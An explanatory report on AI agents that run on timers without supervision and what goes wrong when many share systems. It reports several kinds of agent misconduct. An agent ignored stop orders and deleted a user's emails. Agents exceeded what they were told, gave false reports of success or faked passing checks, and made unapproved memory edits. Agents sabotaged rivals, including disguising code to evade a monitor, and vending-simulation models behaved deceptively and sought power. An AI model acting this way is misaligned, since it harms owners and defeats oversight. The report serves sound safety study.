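# AI agents that act repeatedly without human supervision: what goes wrong when many run at once

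## What it means for AI agents to act on their own schedules

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools so that it can plan and carry out actions over many steps. Most early agents started work when a person typed a request and stopped once they had dealt with it. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offered agents that can start work without a new request. A timer or an incoming email starts the agent, which reads notes from its earlier sessions, acts, and then waits for the next trigger. This cycle can repeat until the agent's owner, the person or organisation that set it up, switches it off. Many of these agents work for different owners on the same websites and in the same code repositories, so some of what each agent reads and reacts to is other agents' work. Some risks come from a single unreliable agent running for a long time, while others appear only when several agents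 interact.

### How a language model becomes a standing agent

A language model on its own takes in text, produces more text, and stops. It has no clock or hard disk, and it cannot send an email. To make an agent, developers connect the model to an ordinary program that sends it a block of text called the context, which contains instructions, the task and a list of tools such as "read a file" or "run a command". If the model's output calls for a tool, the program runs it, adds the result to the context and sends the updated context back to the model, which produces the next step. The loop ends when the output contains no tool call. The working definition of such a system in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) also requires that people check on it far less often than it acts.

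The context has a maximum length, and an agent that runs for days will fill it. The surrounding program then compresses the older part of the transcript, which records the agent's reasoning, actions and results. The model loses whatever the compression drops unless the agent has already saved it in a file.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents, is a useful example because researchers have watched it closely. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six OpenClaw agents in early 2026, each on its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of storage, and connected them to email and the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave the agents unrestricted use of the command line, in some cases with administrator rights. Twenty people interacted with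 the agents over two weeks, some kindly and some trying to break things.

In the version studied, an OpenClaw agent's memory was a folder of plain text files. At every turn (one waking of the agent, in which it reads its context, decides and acts), the program pasted several of these files into the context: operating instructions, a persona and notes about the user. It truncated any file longer than 20,000 characters, a limit the owner could change. Lasting facts went into one curated file, which the agent saw only in private conversations, and running notes went into a daily log. The agent could use a search tool to look through the rest. Shortly before compressing a long transcript, the program ran a silent extra turn that prompted the model to write down anything important.

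The agent could edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. An agent's later behaviour therefore depends on what it wrote in earlier turns, even if nobody has read those notes. The default instructions told the model to read the recent daily logs, but the program itself did not appear to load them, so recall depended on the model following that instruction. Shapira and colleagues found memory across sessions "fairly unreliable" in practice.

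### One heartbeat, one scheduled job

A heartbeat is a timer that wakes an agent at a fixed interval to check whether anything needs doing. In OpenClaw, the gateway runs this timer. The gateway is the background program that links the model to its tools and chat channels. The default interval is 30 minutes. The steps below follow OpenClaw's documentation from the spring of 2026.

When the timer fires, the gateway checks whether the agent is busy. If it is, the gateway skips the heartbeat and tries again later. It also skips the heartbeat if the owner's checklist file exists but is empty. Otherwise, it sends the model a standard message in place of a user's message. The message tells the model to read the checklist, follow it strictly, avoid reviving old tasks from past chats, and reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. A sample checklist has three items: scan the inboxes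 for anything urgent, check in lightly with the owner if it is daytime and nothing else is pending, and, if a task is blocked, write down what is missing and ask next time.

The model works through the list with its tools. If it finds an urgent email, it can reply, run a script or send the owner an alert. If it finds nothing, it returns the code word, and the gateway discards the reply if it contains no more than 300 characters of other text. The process runs again at 10:30 and every half hour after that, 48 times a day.

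In this design, the model itself judges what needs attention. After an "all well", the owner hears nothing, whether the agent did nothing or did something it considered routine, and has to open the transcript to find out which. A heartbeat that carries the full conversation history can use about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text), while one that starts fresh uses 2,000 to 5,000. At 48 heartbeats a day, that is 4.8 million tokens compared with at most 240,000. Owners therefore have a good financial reason to wake their agents with little knowledge of what happened before.

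A scheduled job fixes the task and the time in advance. Shapira and colleagues give the example of a daily briefing at 7 a.m. The gateway stores the job on disk, so a restart does not erase it. OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, another page of the documentation, stresses that the scheduler runs in the gateway and not in the model, so the job runs even if no conversation is open. At 7:00, when the owner may still be asleep, the gateway can start a separate session without the main chat history, give the model the stored instruction, let it call whatever tools it needs, and post the result to a chosen channel. Alternatively, it can place the job in the agent's main conversation, to run at the next heartbeat.

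OpenClaw has since rebuilt its scheduling system. OpenClaw's release notes for *v2026.8.1* group heartbeats and scheduled jobs under "Automations" and retire the checklist file that the study's agents relied on. OpenClaw now disables a recurring job after ten failed runs in a row. According to its current documentation, *Automation schedules*, a half-hourly check is an ordinary scheduled job, and a job can also start when a program exits or when certain lines appear in a log. An agent can propose the time of its next check, within limits that the owner sets.

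Other companies have settled on much the same design. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers, points out that an "always-on" agent is idle most of the time and wakes for short runs. Such an agent has five parts: an inbox for events, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. Without the inbox, each event would call the agent directly. Even a single agent could then start two competing runs if two events arrived together, and a crash could lose an event.

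### Autonomy, persistence and supervision

People use "autonomous" for at least three separate properties of these systems. Autonomy in the narrow sense is which tools and accounts an agent can use, and how much money it can spend, without asking. Persistence is how long it keeps running and carrying its notes forward. Supervision is whether anyone approves its actions beforehand or watches them as they happen. Syed and colleagues likewise list run length, the reach of an agent's tools and limited oversight as distinct features, each with its own risks.

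Broad permissions, continuous operation and lack of supervision don't always go together. An agent that can only read a news site and write summaries may run unwatched for a year and do little damage. An agent with administrator rights can wipe a disk in its first minute, even while its owner is watching. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had broad permissions and ran around the clock, but they were not really unsupervised, because researchers talked to them constantly and started most of their actions.

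An agent may also have permission to do things it can't do competently. Shapira and colleagues placed their agents at level 2 on a 0-to-5 autonomy scale, which means they could carry out well-defined sub-tasks. Only at level 3 does an agent also notice when a situation is beyond it and hand control to a person. The agents therefore had nearly unlimited rights over their machines but couldn't reliably recognise when they were unable to handle a situation, so deployments like this need someone else to notice.

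The agents mostly waited and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions. Ash, one of the Kimi agents, did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. In principle, an agent with a long-term goal could write a to-do list into its heartbeat checklist and work through it, half an hour at a time, without further orders, but the researchers saw this very rarely.

Bugs in heartbeats and scheduled jobs are part of the explanation. Tasks often failed to fire, so a person would restart the job or message the agent to check its email. In one exchange, a participant complained that Ash kept replying that his emails had arrived empty and blaming him for it. Ash looked at its log and reported that its automatic email check had last run more than ten hours earlier. It had not detected the gap until he pressed it. The researchers upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, midway through the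 study, which fixed some of the faults, but they still saw no self-directed work of this kind without explicit instructions.

That result is some evidence against the idea that agents constantly invent projects for themselves. But it covers six agents and two models from the beginning of 2026, and there are reasons to think it will soon be out of date. Anthropic attributes the renewed interest in always-on agents to falling prices and to models that better understand what users intend and when to check in. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, solving a task with the company's Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less than with Opus 5; on ordinary work the saving was 40%. Anthropic sells such agents and so has an interest in making these claims, though the prices at least are easy to check. Even an agent with no initiative of its own can act unsupervised if it runs on a schedule that its owner wrote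 once and forgot.

### Which products work this way

OpenAI introduced its version of these agents, called dots, in September 2026. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, keeps working after the user leaves, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. On 2 December, OpenAI made dots available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide and switched them on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper and checks the shop's price-match policy on its own, but starts the refund request only after the owner agrees.

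Google's equivalent is Gemini Spark, which the company announced for AI Pro subscribers in Australia in July 2026. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) describes an agent that works in the background even with the laptop closed and the phone locked. Users can set a task to run at intervals, such as every Monday morning, or on a condition, such as the arrival of an email, according to *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark*.

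Programmers have had similar tools for longer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can repeat an instruction on a timer. If the user doesn't set an interval, the model picks one between a minute and an hour, based on what it has just observed. If the user gives no instruction, it continues unfinished work and looks after the open code change. It may take irreversible steps, such as deleting something, only if they continue what the conversation has already authorised. Anthropic makes these recurring tasks expire after seven days to limit how long a forgotten loop can run, but the expiry doesn't change the agent's permissions. For longer-lived work, users can turn to cloud tasks, which run on Anthropic's machines while the user's computer is off.

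These agents operate in shared environments. Thousands may watch the same flats, shops and code repositories, and Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, signed up 2.6 million agents within weeks of opening.

### Why safe agents need not make a safe collection

The most complete account of what can go wrong between agents predates most of these products. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and by whether people want them to cooperate.

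Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together, like two drivers who both want to avoid a crash and swerve the same way. In a conflict, the agents' goals overlap only in part, and they end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Wars and overfishing are both examples. Collusion is cooperation between agents that people wanted to compete, such as pricing agents in a market. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, which stem from the agents' goals, because more capable agents may do more harm in pursuing those goals.

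Behind the three failures they find seven risk factors, which overlap and which also apply to people and companies:

- information asymmetries: agents know different things, which makes deception and mistaken conflict possible;
- network effects: a small change in the agents or in their connections changes the behaviour of the whole group;
- selection pressures: training, and the choices of those who deploy agents, favour undesirable behaviour;
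- destabilising dynamics: agents adapt to one another and produce feedback loops;
- commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss gains that both sides want;
- emergent agency: a group acquires goals or abilities that no member has;
- multi-agent security: the connections between agents open new routes of attack.

Testing each agent alone is not enough, even if a developer has tried it in a thousand situations and found every action acceptable. When other agents are present, they produce part of what the agent reads, so it may face situations unlike any the developer tested. Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on what other agents do at the same moment, just as driving on the left is safe only if other drivers do the same.

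Hammond and colleagues tested the driving case in an experiment. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another copy on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left. A vision model described road scenes to both, and each chose its move. Before this training, pairs of models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, or 5%. Afterwards they failed in 31 of 40, or 77.5%, even though each model was following a rule that works well when all drivers share it.

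The experimenters built the clash into the setup, and the models are several generations old, so the 77.5% figure does not estimate how often agents will clash in the real world. The experiment does show that training each agent to behave correctly by its own owner's standards can make the pair behave worse. Training each agent better on the same rules would not have helped.

If every Claude Code user's hourly task ran exactly on the hour, many would call Anthropic's servers at the same moment, though no single task would be at fault. Anthropic therefore delays most recurring tasks by up to half the gap between runs, with a maximum delay of 30 minutes. OpenClaw spreads its own on-the-hour jobs over as much as five minutes. This works because one company writes the scheduler for all the agents that use it. Agents with different owners and different software have no shared scheduler to spread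 out their runs.

If two owners want incompatible things, even perfectly obedient agents will continue the dispute, perhaps faster than the owners would have. Errors that are tolerable in one agent can also compound as other agents build on them. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report*, a summary from February 2025, most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, and developers were building and testing their systems in isolation. The products of 2026 cast doubt on the first of these claims.

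However, some failures in a large group of agents don't depend on interaction between them. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake once in every thousand turns, a rate chosen only for illustration. If a heartbeat starts a turn every half hour, the agent will make such a mistake about once every three weeks. A thousand of these agents, with no contact between them, will make an average of 48 harmful mistakes a day. Hammond and colleagues leave such faults out of their taxonomy because a single agent would also produce them if it ran for long enough.

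## How one agent goes off course over weeks of unsupervised runs

If an agent wakes every half hour and each turn carries an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of a harmful mistake (an illustrative rate), it has about a 95% chance of getting through a day without one. That chance falls to one half after 693 turns, a little over two weeks. Over 30 days the agent takes 1,440 turns, and the chance that all of them go well is 0.999^1440, or about 24%.

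*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses a half-life to summarise how agents do on longer tasks. If the failure rate is constant, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The essay describes the evidence for a constant rate as only suggestive and offers the model partly as a baseline for measuring departures, and later studies have found large ones.

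### Where the simple calculation misleads

An agent is more likely to make an error right after it has made one. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in software repair, computer use and bioinformatics. In the software runs, an agent's next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap may exist because agents make more errors throughout hard tasks.

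If each step depends only on the one before, the software figures imply that about 4.8% of all steps are wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, about 9% of 50-step runs would be error-free. Because the errors cluster, the share is about 21%, and the other runs contain longer strings of mistakes. A few good days are therefore weaker evidence about the bad days than the simple formula suggests.

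Agents also repair some of their errors, and the repair rate deserves as much attention as the error rate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* by Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) illustrates this with a small model that uses invented numbers. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that already contains one has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, only about a tenth of runs survive 100 steps. If an agent has a 25% chance of repairing the error at each step, about six tenths survive, although it makes new errors at the same rate.

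How often agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on whether anything visibly breaks. After a first mistake, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied solved the task in 30.5% of runs. When nothing looked broken, they caught the mistake themselves only about one time in seven. Software agents often overlooked their errors but still solved 72% of their tasks, because failing tests pointed them to the fault. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, most agents similarly got past explicit error messages eventually but lost track of details when no error prompted them. An agent that looks after an inbox has no test suite, so it gets no error message when it sends a polite, well-written email to the wrong person.

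The simple model is least accurate for errors that an agent stores. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how a wrong assumption or a faulty table from early in a run stays in the agent's working material, and later steps build on it as if it were correct. Wang, Wen and colleagues give an example from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

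They also traced 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents worked on one task. The original error typically occurred about 18% of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, these figures don't measure how often agents correct themselves. They suggest that an agent can have the information it needs to catch an error and still carry on. If a long-running agent writes a false belief into its notes on day three, it may read that belief again on every later day.

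### Instructions that disappear when the context is compressed

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. Yue had used the agent on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. She then asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his weblog, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compression of the agent's context, and the agent lost that instruction.

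A screenshot of the chat shows the agent running commands to clear out old mail. Yue asked what was going on at 6:00 pm and told it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, but it kept going. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on and killed the processes.

The explanation comes from Yue's own reading of events, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and wondered afterwards whether she had missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three later orders to stop.

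An experiment has since shown that the mechanism is real. For *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, an inbox and much the same instruction. In each of 100 sessions, they compressed the context at 100,000 tokens and then sent a neutral message such as "continue". No agent deleted anything before compression. Afterwards, agents deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the rule. The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions, so in most sessions where the rule was lost, the agent still deleted nothing without approval. Repeating the rule after compression cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so some agents broke a rule they had just read.

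The result holds beyond one model. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents on seven models a workplace rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. None did while the rule was still in their context. After the context was compressed, they broke it in 30% of trials overall, but the rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5. Chen compressed the context into very short summaries, which raises these rates.

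Whether an agent broke a rule depended more on the model that wrote the summary than on the model that acted on it. On the workplace rules, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of trials when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compression also put rules typed in chat at serious risk, but it had no effect on rules in the system message, the standing instructions that the surrounding program keeps intact. OpenClaw reloads the rules in its operating-instructions file into the context at every turn, but an instruction like Yue's exists only in the conversation.

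Stronger models have reduced the problem without removing it. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models on tasks lasting hours. For models with a context of about a million tokens, the timing of compression made no measurable difference to scores. But in one task that came with three rules against cheating, the summaries often left rules out. Each summary is written from the one before, so the losses grew, from about one rule on average in the first summary to about two in the tenth. The average summary by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

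Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which summaries lost 6% of users' requests about what to build but 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can recover much of what it was asked to build from the files it has already written, but those files don't record what it was told not to touch. Losing a rule need not cause a violation, though. In the cheating task, the agents that cheated had begun before the first compression.

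### Reports of success that the system contradicts

A false report of completion is worse when an agent runs unattended, because the agent may read "done" in the log on its next turn and move on. It causes little trouble if the owner checks it the same day.

In the first case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher gave an agent named Ash, which belonged to someone else, a made-up password to keep secret. After Ash revealed that a secret existed, the researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When the researcher kept pressing, Ash proposed resetting its whole email setup, which it called the "nuclear" option, asked for confirmation, and went ahead. The reset locked Ash out of its own mail, and its owner had to reinstall the software by hand.

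Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the reset had affected only the local software, and the owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The next day, when the owner asked for a public summary of the previous day, Ash relied on its false report and posted on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work". The reset did disproportionate damage, and asking the researcher to change the password would have been simpler. Shapira and colleagues describe several cases of this kind but did not set out to measure how common they are.

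The problem also occurs outside small open-source set-ups. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or faked a passing check, mostly in open-ended scientific tasks without an automatic test. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a supervisor who reads only an agent's final message will miss most of these failures.

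In the fifth case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations. Each started a file with no size limit and added to it after every exchange. The researcher then sent a series of emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and the email server stopped working after the tenth. The attachments caused the failure, not the memory files, but the agents had let both pile up without telling the owner. The case involved no false report, and each action was arguably reasonable by itself. A calculation based on errors per turn would miss this kind of failure because the harm came from the total.

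Missing stopping conditions cause similar trouble. One agent was told to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. Its owners revised its instructions for days before they limited it to unread mail. Two agents without a stopping condition can also keep answering each other.

### Gradual changes of goal

Goal drift is when an agent moves away from its assigned objective even though that objective is still in its instructions. Arike and colleagues tested for it in 2025 with a stock-trading simulation and found that several models of the time drifted. For example, they instructed the agent to maximise profit while showing it news items and messages from simulated colleagues urging it to buy shares in low-emission companies instead. They scored drift from 0, when all the money was in shares that served the assigned goal, to 1, when all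 of it was in the others.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on newer models. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, drifted from its goal, while the newer models hardly drifted. The researchers then let the newer models take over a simulation in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the wrong direction. Some others identified the correct goal but failed to sell the shares that no longer fitted it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

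This second result matters more for standing agents, because an owner can switch an agent to a better model and keep its old notes and history, so the better model starts from the record of a worse one. In a related test, the researchers changed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, and Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal. The tests are short, since 30 steps correspond to about 15 hours of half-hourly heartbeats. Results also differed between the trading game and a simulated emergency room, and the models date from 2025.

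A model's training, as well as its history, can affect how an agent drifts. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but kept following instructions that favoured them. Violations tended to increase over time, especially when the environment contained comments in favour of the forbidden choice. Some owners might welcome this drift, but it means that an agent that follows an instruction on the first day may not follow it later. *ContextEcho* (2026), which draws on 57 long coding sessions by real users, found a milder form, in which even frontier models drifted from their usual assistant manner.

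### Instructions that the agent rewrites

An agent that can edit its own instruction files can turn a passing mistake into a standing rule, but it can also use those files to record a correction. After deleting Yue's emails, her agent told her that it had written a hard rule into its memory to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. If the program loads that file at every turn, the new rule is less likely to be lost than her original instruction was.

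Ash's edits were less helpful. A researcher who was not Ash's owner objected that Ash had named him in a public post, and he kept demanding larger amends. At his request, Ash removed researchers' names and descriptions from its memory files and said that the record was gone. The names were still in the current conversation, and another researcher soon noticed the contradiction. The edit changed what Ash would remember in future sessions, and the owner had not approved it.

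These cases show that agents make lasting edits for good and bad reasons. They don't show how an agent's instructions change over months of such edits. Measuring that would require comparing the files at regular intervals. The trading experiments can't show it either, because only the researchers controlled the instructions.

### Tests that last a simulated year

The longest controlled tests put an agent in charge of a business. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by Andon Labs, an agent runs a vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Runs in the original version exceeded 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) recounts that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered. Typical triggers were misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders. The collapses did not coincide with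 the context filling up, so lost memory cannot fully explain them.

Those are early results. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which covers a full simulated year, adds hostile suppliers and late deliveries, and averages five runs per model. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did markedly better on it than earlier models. In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5. In that version, three agents ran competing machines and could email each other, so the figure isn't comparable with the solo scores. Five runs are too few to rule out rare collapses. If each run had a 10% chance of collapsing, five runs would show no collapse 59% of the time.

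Trials with real goods have gone worse, though they used older models. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. Futurism reports that in a later trial at a newspaper's office, one agent ran a kiosk with $1,000 to start and a second acted as its chief executive. The kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. The AI Village, a public experiment that began in April 2025, is weaker evidence about single agents because its agents work side by side and share a chat.

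Better business results have not consistently come with better conduct. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs recalls that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had shown deceptive and power-seeking behaviour in the simulation. Opus 4.8 behaved better, but Claude Fable 5, the newer model tested in June, moved back towards that behaviour and produced justifications for it.

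## Agents colliding over shared files, systems and resources

An agent that never drifts can still do damage if another agent is changing the same thing. Suppose a shop keeps its stock count in a file that two agents can edit, and the file says 100. Agent A reads it, sells 30 units and calculates that 70 remain. Before A saves the new figure, agent B also reads 100, sells 50 and calculates that 50 remain. Then both save. The file ends at 70 if A saves last and at 50 if B does, but the shop has only 20 units left. Programmers call this a lost update, because one agent's save overwrites the other's. If the file says 50, the agents could sell 30 units that the shop doesn't have.

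Both agents subtracted correctly, and neither sees an error message. *Position* (2026), a paper that traces many failures in groups of agents to bad timing, notes that neither agent detects a conflict. Ordinary programs have the same problem, but they usually read a value and write it back within milliseconds. The conference slides for *Position* point out that a language model may reason for seconds or minutes in between. If other agents change the stock file at random moments, once every ten minutes on average, a program that needs 10 milliseconds between reading and writing will overlap with a change about once in 60,000 updates. An agent that needs a minute will overlap with one in nearly a tenth of its updates.

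### Locks and version checks

A lock lets only one agent at a time use the record. Agent A takes the lock, reads 100, writes 70 and releases it. Agent B has to wait, so it reads 70 and writes 20.

A version check lets both agents work at the same time and detects any conflict when they save. The file has a version number, say 7, and the system accepts a new figure only from an agent that has read the current version. A saves 70, and the version becomes 8. When B tries to save 50 based on version 7, the system rejects the change, and B must read the file again and redo its calculation.

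Locks can cause a deadlock when a task needs more than one record. If agent A has locked the stock file and needs the price list, while agent B has locked the price list and needs the stock file, each will wait for the other forever. The system can break the deadlock by cancelling one agent's work and making it start again. This wastes little if the work took milliseconds, but an agent may lose several minutes of paid reasoning.

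In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested locks and version checks on ten pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks designed to clash. They ran each pair ten times with agents on a cheap DeepSeek model. Without coordination, the result was correct in only 13% of trials. Locks made the results far more reliable, but the agents deadlocked an average of 0.81 times per trial and finished only 4% faster than if they had worked one after the other. Agents tend to read widely before they start, so they lock many things they will never change. With version checks, the system threw away an agent's work an average of 0.95 times per trial. The agents then took longer than if they had worked one after the other, and used 83% more tokens.

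Agents also do badly when they have to manage locks themselves. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes coding tools, describes having agents of equal rank coordinate through a shared file that showed what each was working on. He recalls that agents held locks too long or forgot to release them, and that more prompting didn't help. Twenty agents slowed to the output of one to three. Version checks reduced the overhead but left the agents confused.

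Agents can collide even when each is given its own things to change, which is a common precaution. Lyu and colleagues recorded one such collision on a live cluster, a group of computers that runs many services. A faulty release had left three services on a bad software version, and agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one of those services. A listed the services. B looked up which version its service was running, which was still the bad one, and created the copy from it. Two seconds later, A repaired the three services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version and was waiting to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would have had the right version.

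Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, because every step was correct when the agent took it. Their record leaves some doubt about that, because A saw the new copy in its closing check and decided that it was outside the incident A had to fix. A more careful agent might have checked which version it was running.

One remedy is to rank the agents at the start, because without a ranking, two agents that each adjust to the other's changes may never stop. When an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has read, the system notifies the later one, which repairs only the affected part of its work. This gave correct results in about 95% of trials and was 1.4 times as fast as having the agents work in turn.

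### An outage caused by two automated processes

In October 2025, a collision of this kind caused a major outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, even though its software checked versions. The programs that collided were ordinary automation and used no language model. They maintained the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on.

According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly drew up plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three independent copies of a second program, the enactor, applied these plans. Before starting, each enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied.

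On 19 October, one enactor was unusually slow. While it was still working through an old plan, another enactor applied a much newer one and started a clean-up to delete outdated plans. At about the same moment, the slow enactor reached the database's main address in the Northern Virginia region and, because its check was long out of date, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for the database in that region. None of the enactors could repair the damage, so engineers had to do it by hand.

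The check failed because the enactor ran it only at the start and relied on the result however long the job took. A version check is safe only if the system runs it at the moment of saving. An agent that reads a file early in a long turn and overwrites it at the end without checking again takes the same risk.

The database was back in just under three hours, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14, partly because of a jam during the recovery. A program that manages Amazon's servers had lost its registrations for many of them and tried to renew them all once the database returned. There were so many registrations to renew that attempts timed out before the program could finish, and it put them back in the queue. It made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

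Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects worse incidents once companies let AI agents handle such repairs. Agents could make an outage worse and keep trying to fix it while people struggle to stop them. The AWS case supports only part of this forecast. It shows that automated processes can already break a system in a way they can't repair.

### Ten thousand agents on the half hour

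Agents can also obstruct each other by acting at the same time. If 10,000 agents with half-hourly heartbeats all used one online service, and every timer fired exactly on the hour and the half hour, the service would receive 10,000 requests at once and then none for 30 minutes. Spread evenly over the half hour, the same requests would arrive at about six a second. Even a five-minute spread, like the one OpenClaw applies to its on-the-hour jobs, would reduce the load to about 33 a second.

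If the service can answer only 100 requests a second and agents give up after 30 seconds, about 7,000 of them will fail at the same time. If they all retry immediately, they will overload the service again. The usual fix is for agents to wait before retrying, double the wait after each failure, and add a random delay so that those that failed together don't retry together.

Agents can collide even in small groups. In *HiveMind*, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) started 11 Claude Code agents at once through a single connection, and three failed partway, each after using about 45,000 tokens. They argue that starting the agents five seconds apart would have saved all three. In their simulations, five agents coped, but in groups of ten or more, between 72% and 100% failed. The simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so software with good retries should do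 better. Automatic retries helped more than any other measure tested. With only a cap on simultaneous requests, 82% of agents still failed in one scenario.

Random delays solve the problem only if the agents have no reason to push ahead. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,000 requests. Asking more often helps an agent only while the others hold back, and copies of one model tend to choose the same tactic. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but adds that this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model collaborates.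 The system could also cap each agent's requests, which would not require the agents to agree.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Locks and delays help only if the agents' work can fit together in some order. In another experiment, Anthropic chose tasks that conflicted in any order. In each run, three instances of the same Claude model worked from separate virtual machines on a fourth machine, which held an application's Python backend. Each instance had to rewrite that backend in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. A lock would not have resolved the conflict, because the next agent in line would have replaced the finished version. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model.

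Anthropic reports that it consistently saw a turf war between the agents. All the models quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. In one run, Opus 4.6 planned to have its Rust version report itself as TypeScript so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring program would leave it alone.

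The models differed mostly in how the conflict ended. Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all of them agreed on how to end the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

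The 98% figure describes only how runs ended. In some runs, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 locked the other agents out before reversing this and making peace. Anthropic warns that models that are better at carrying out tasks can also use force sooner.

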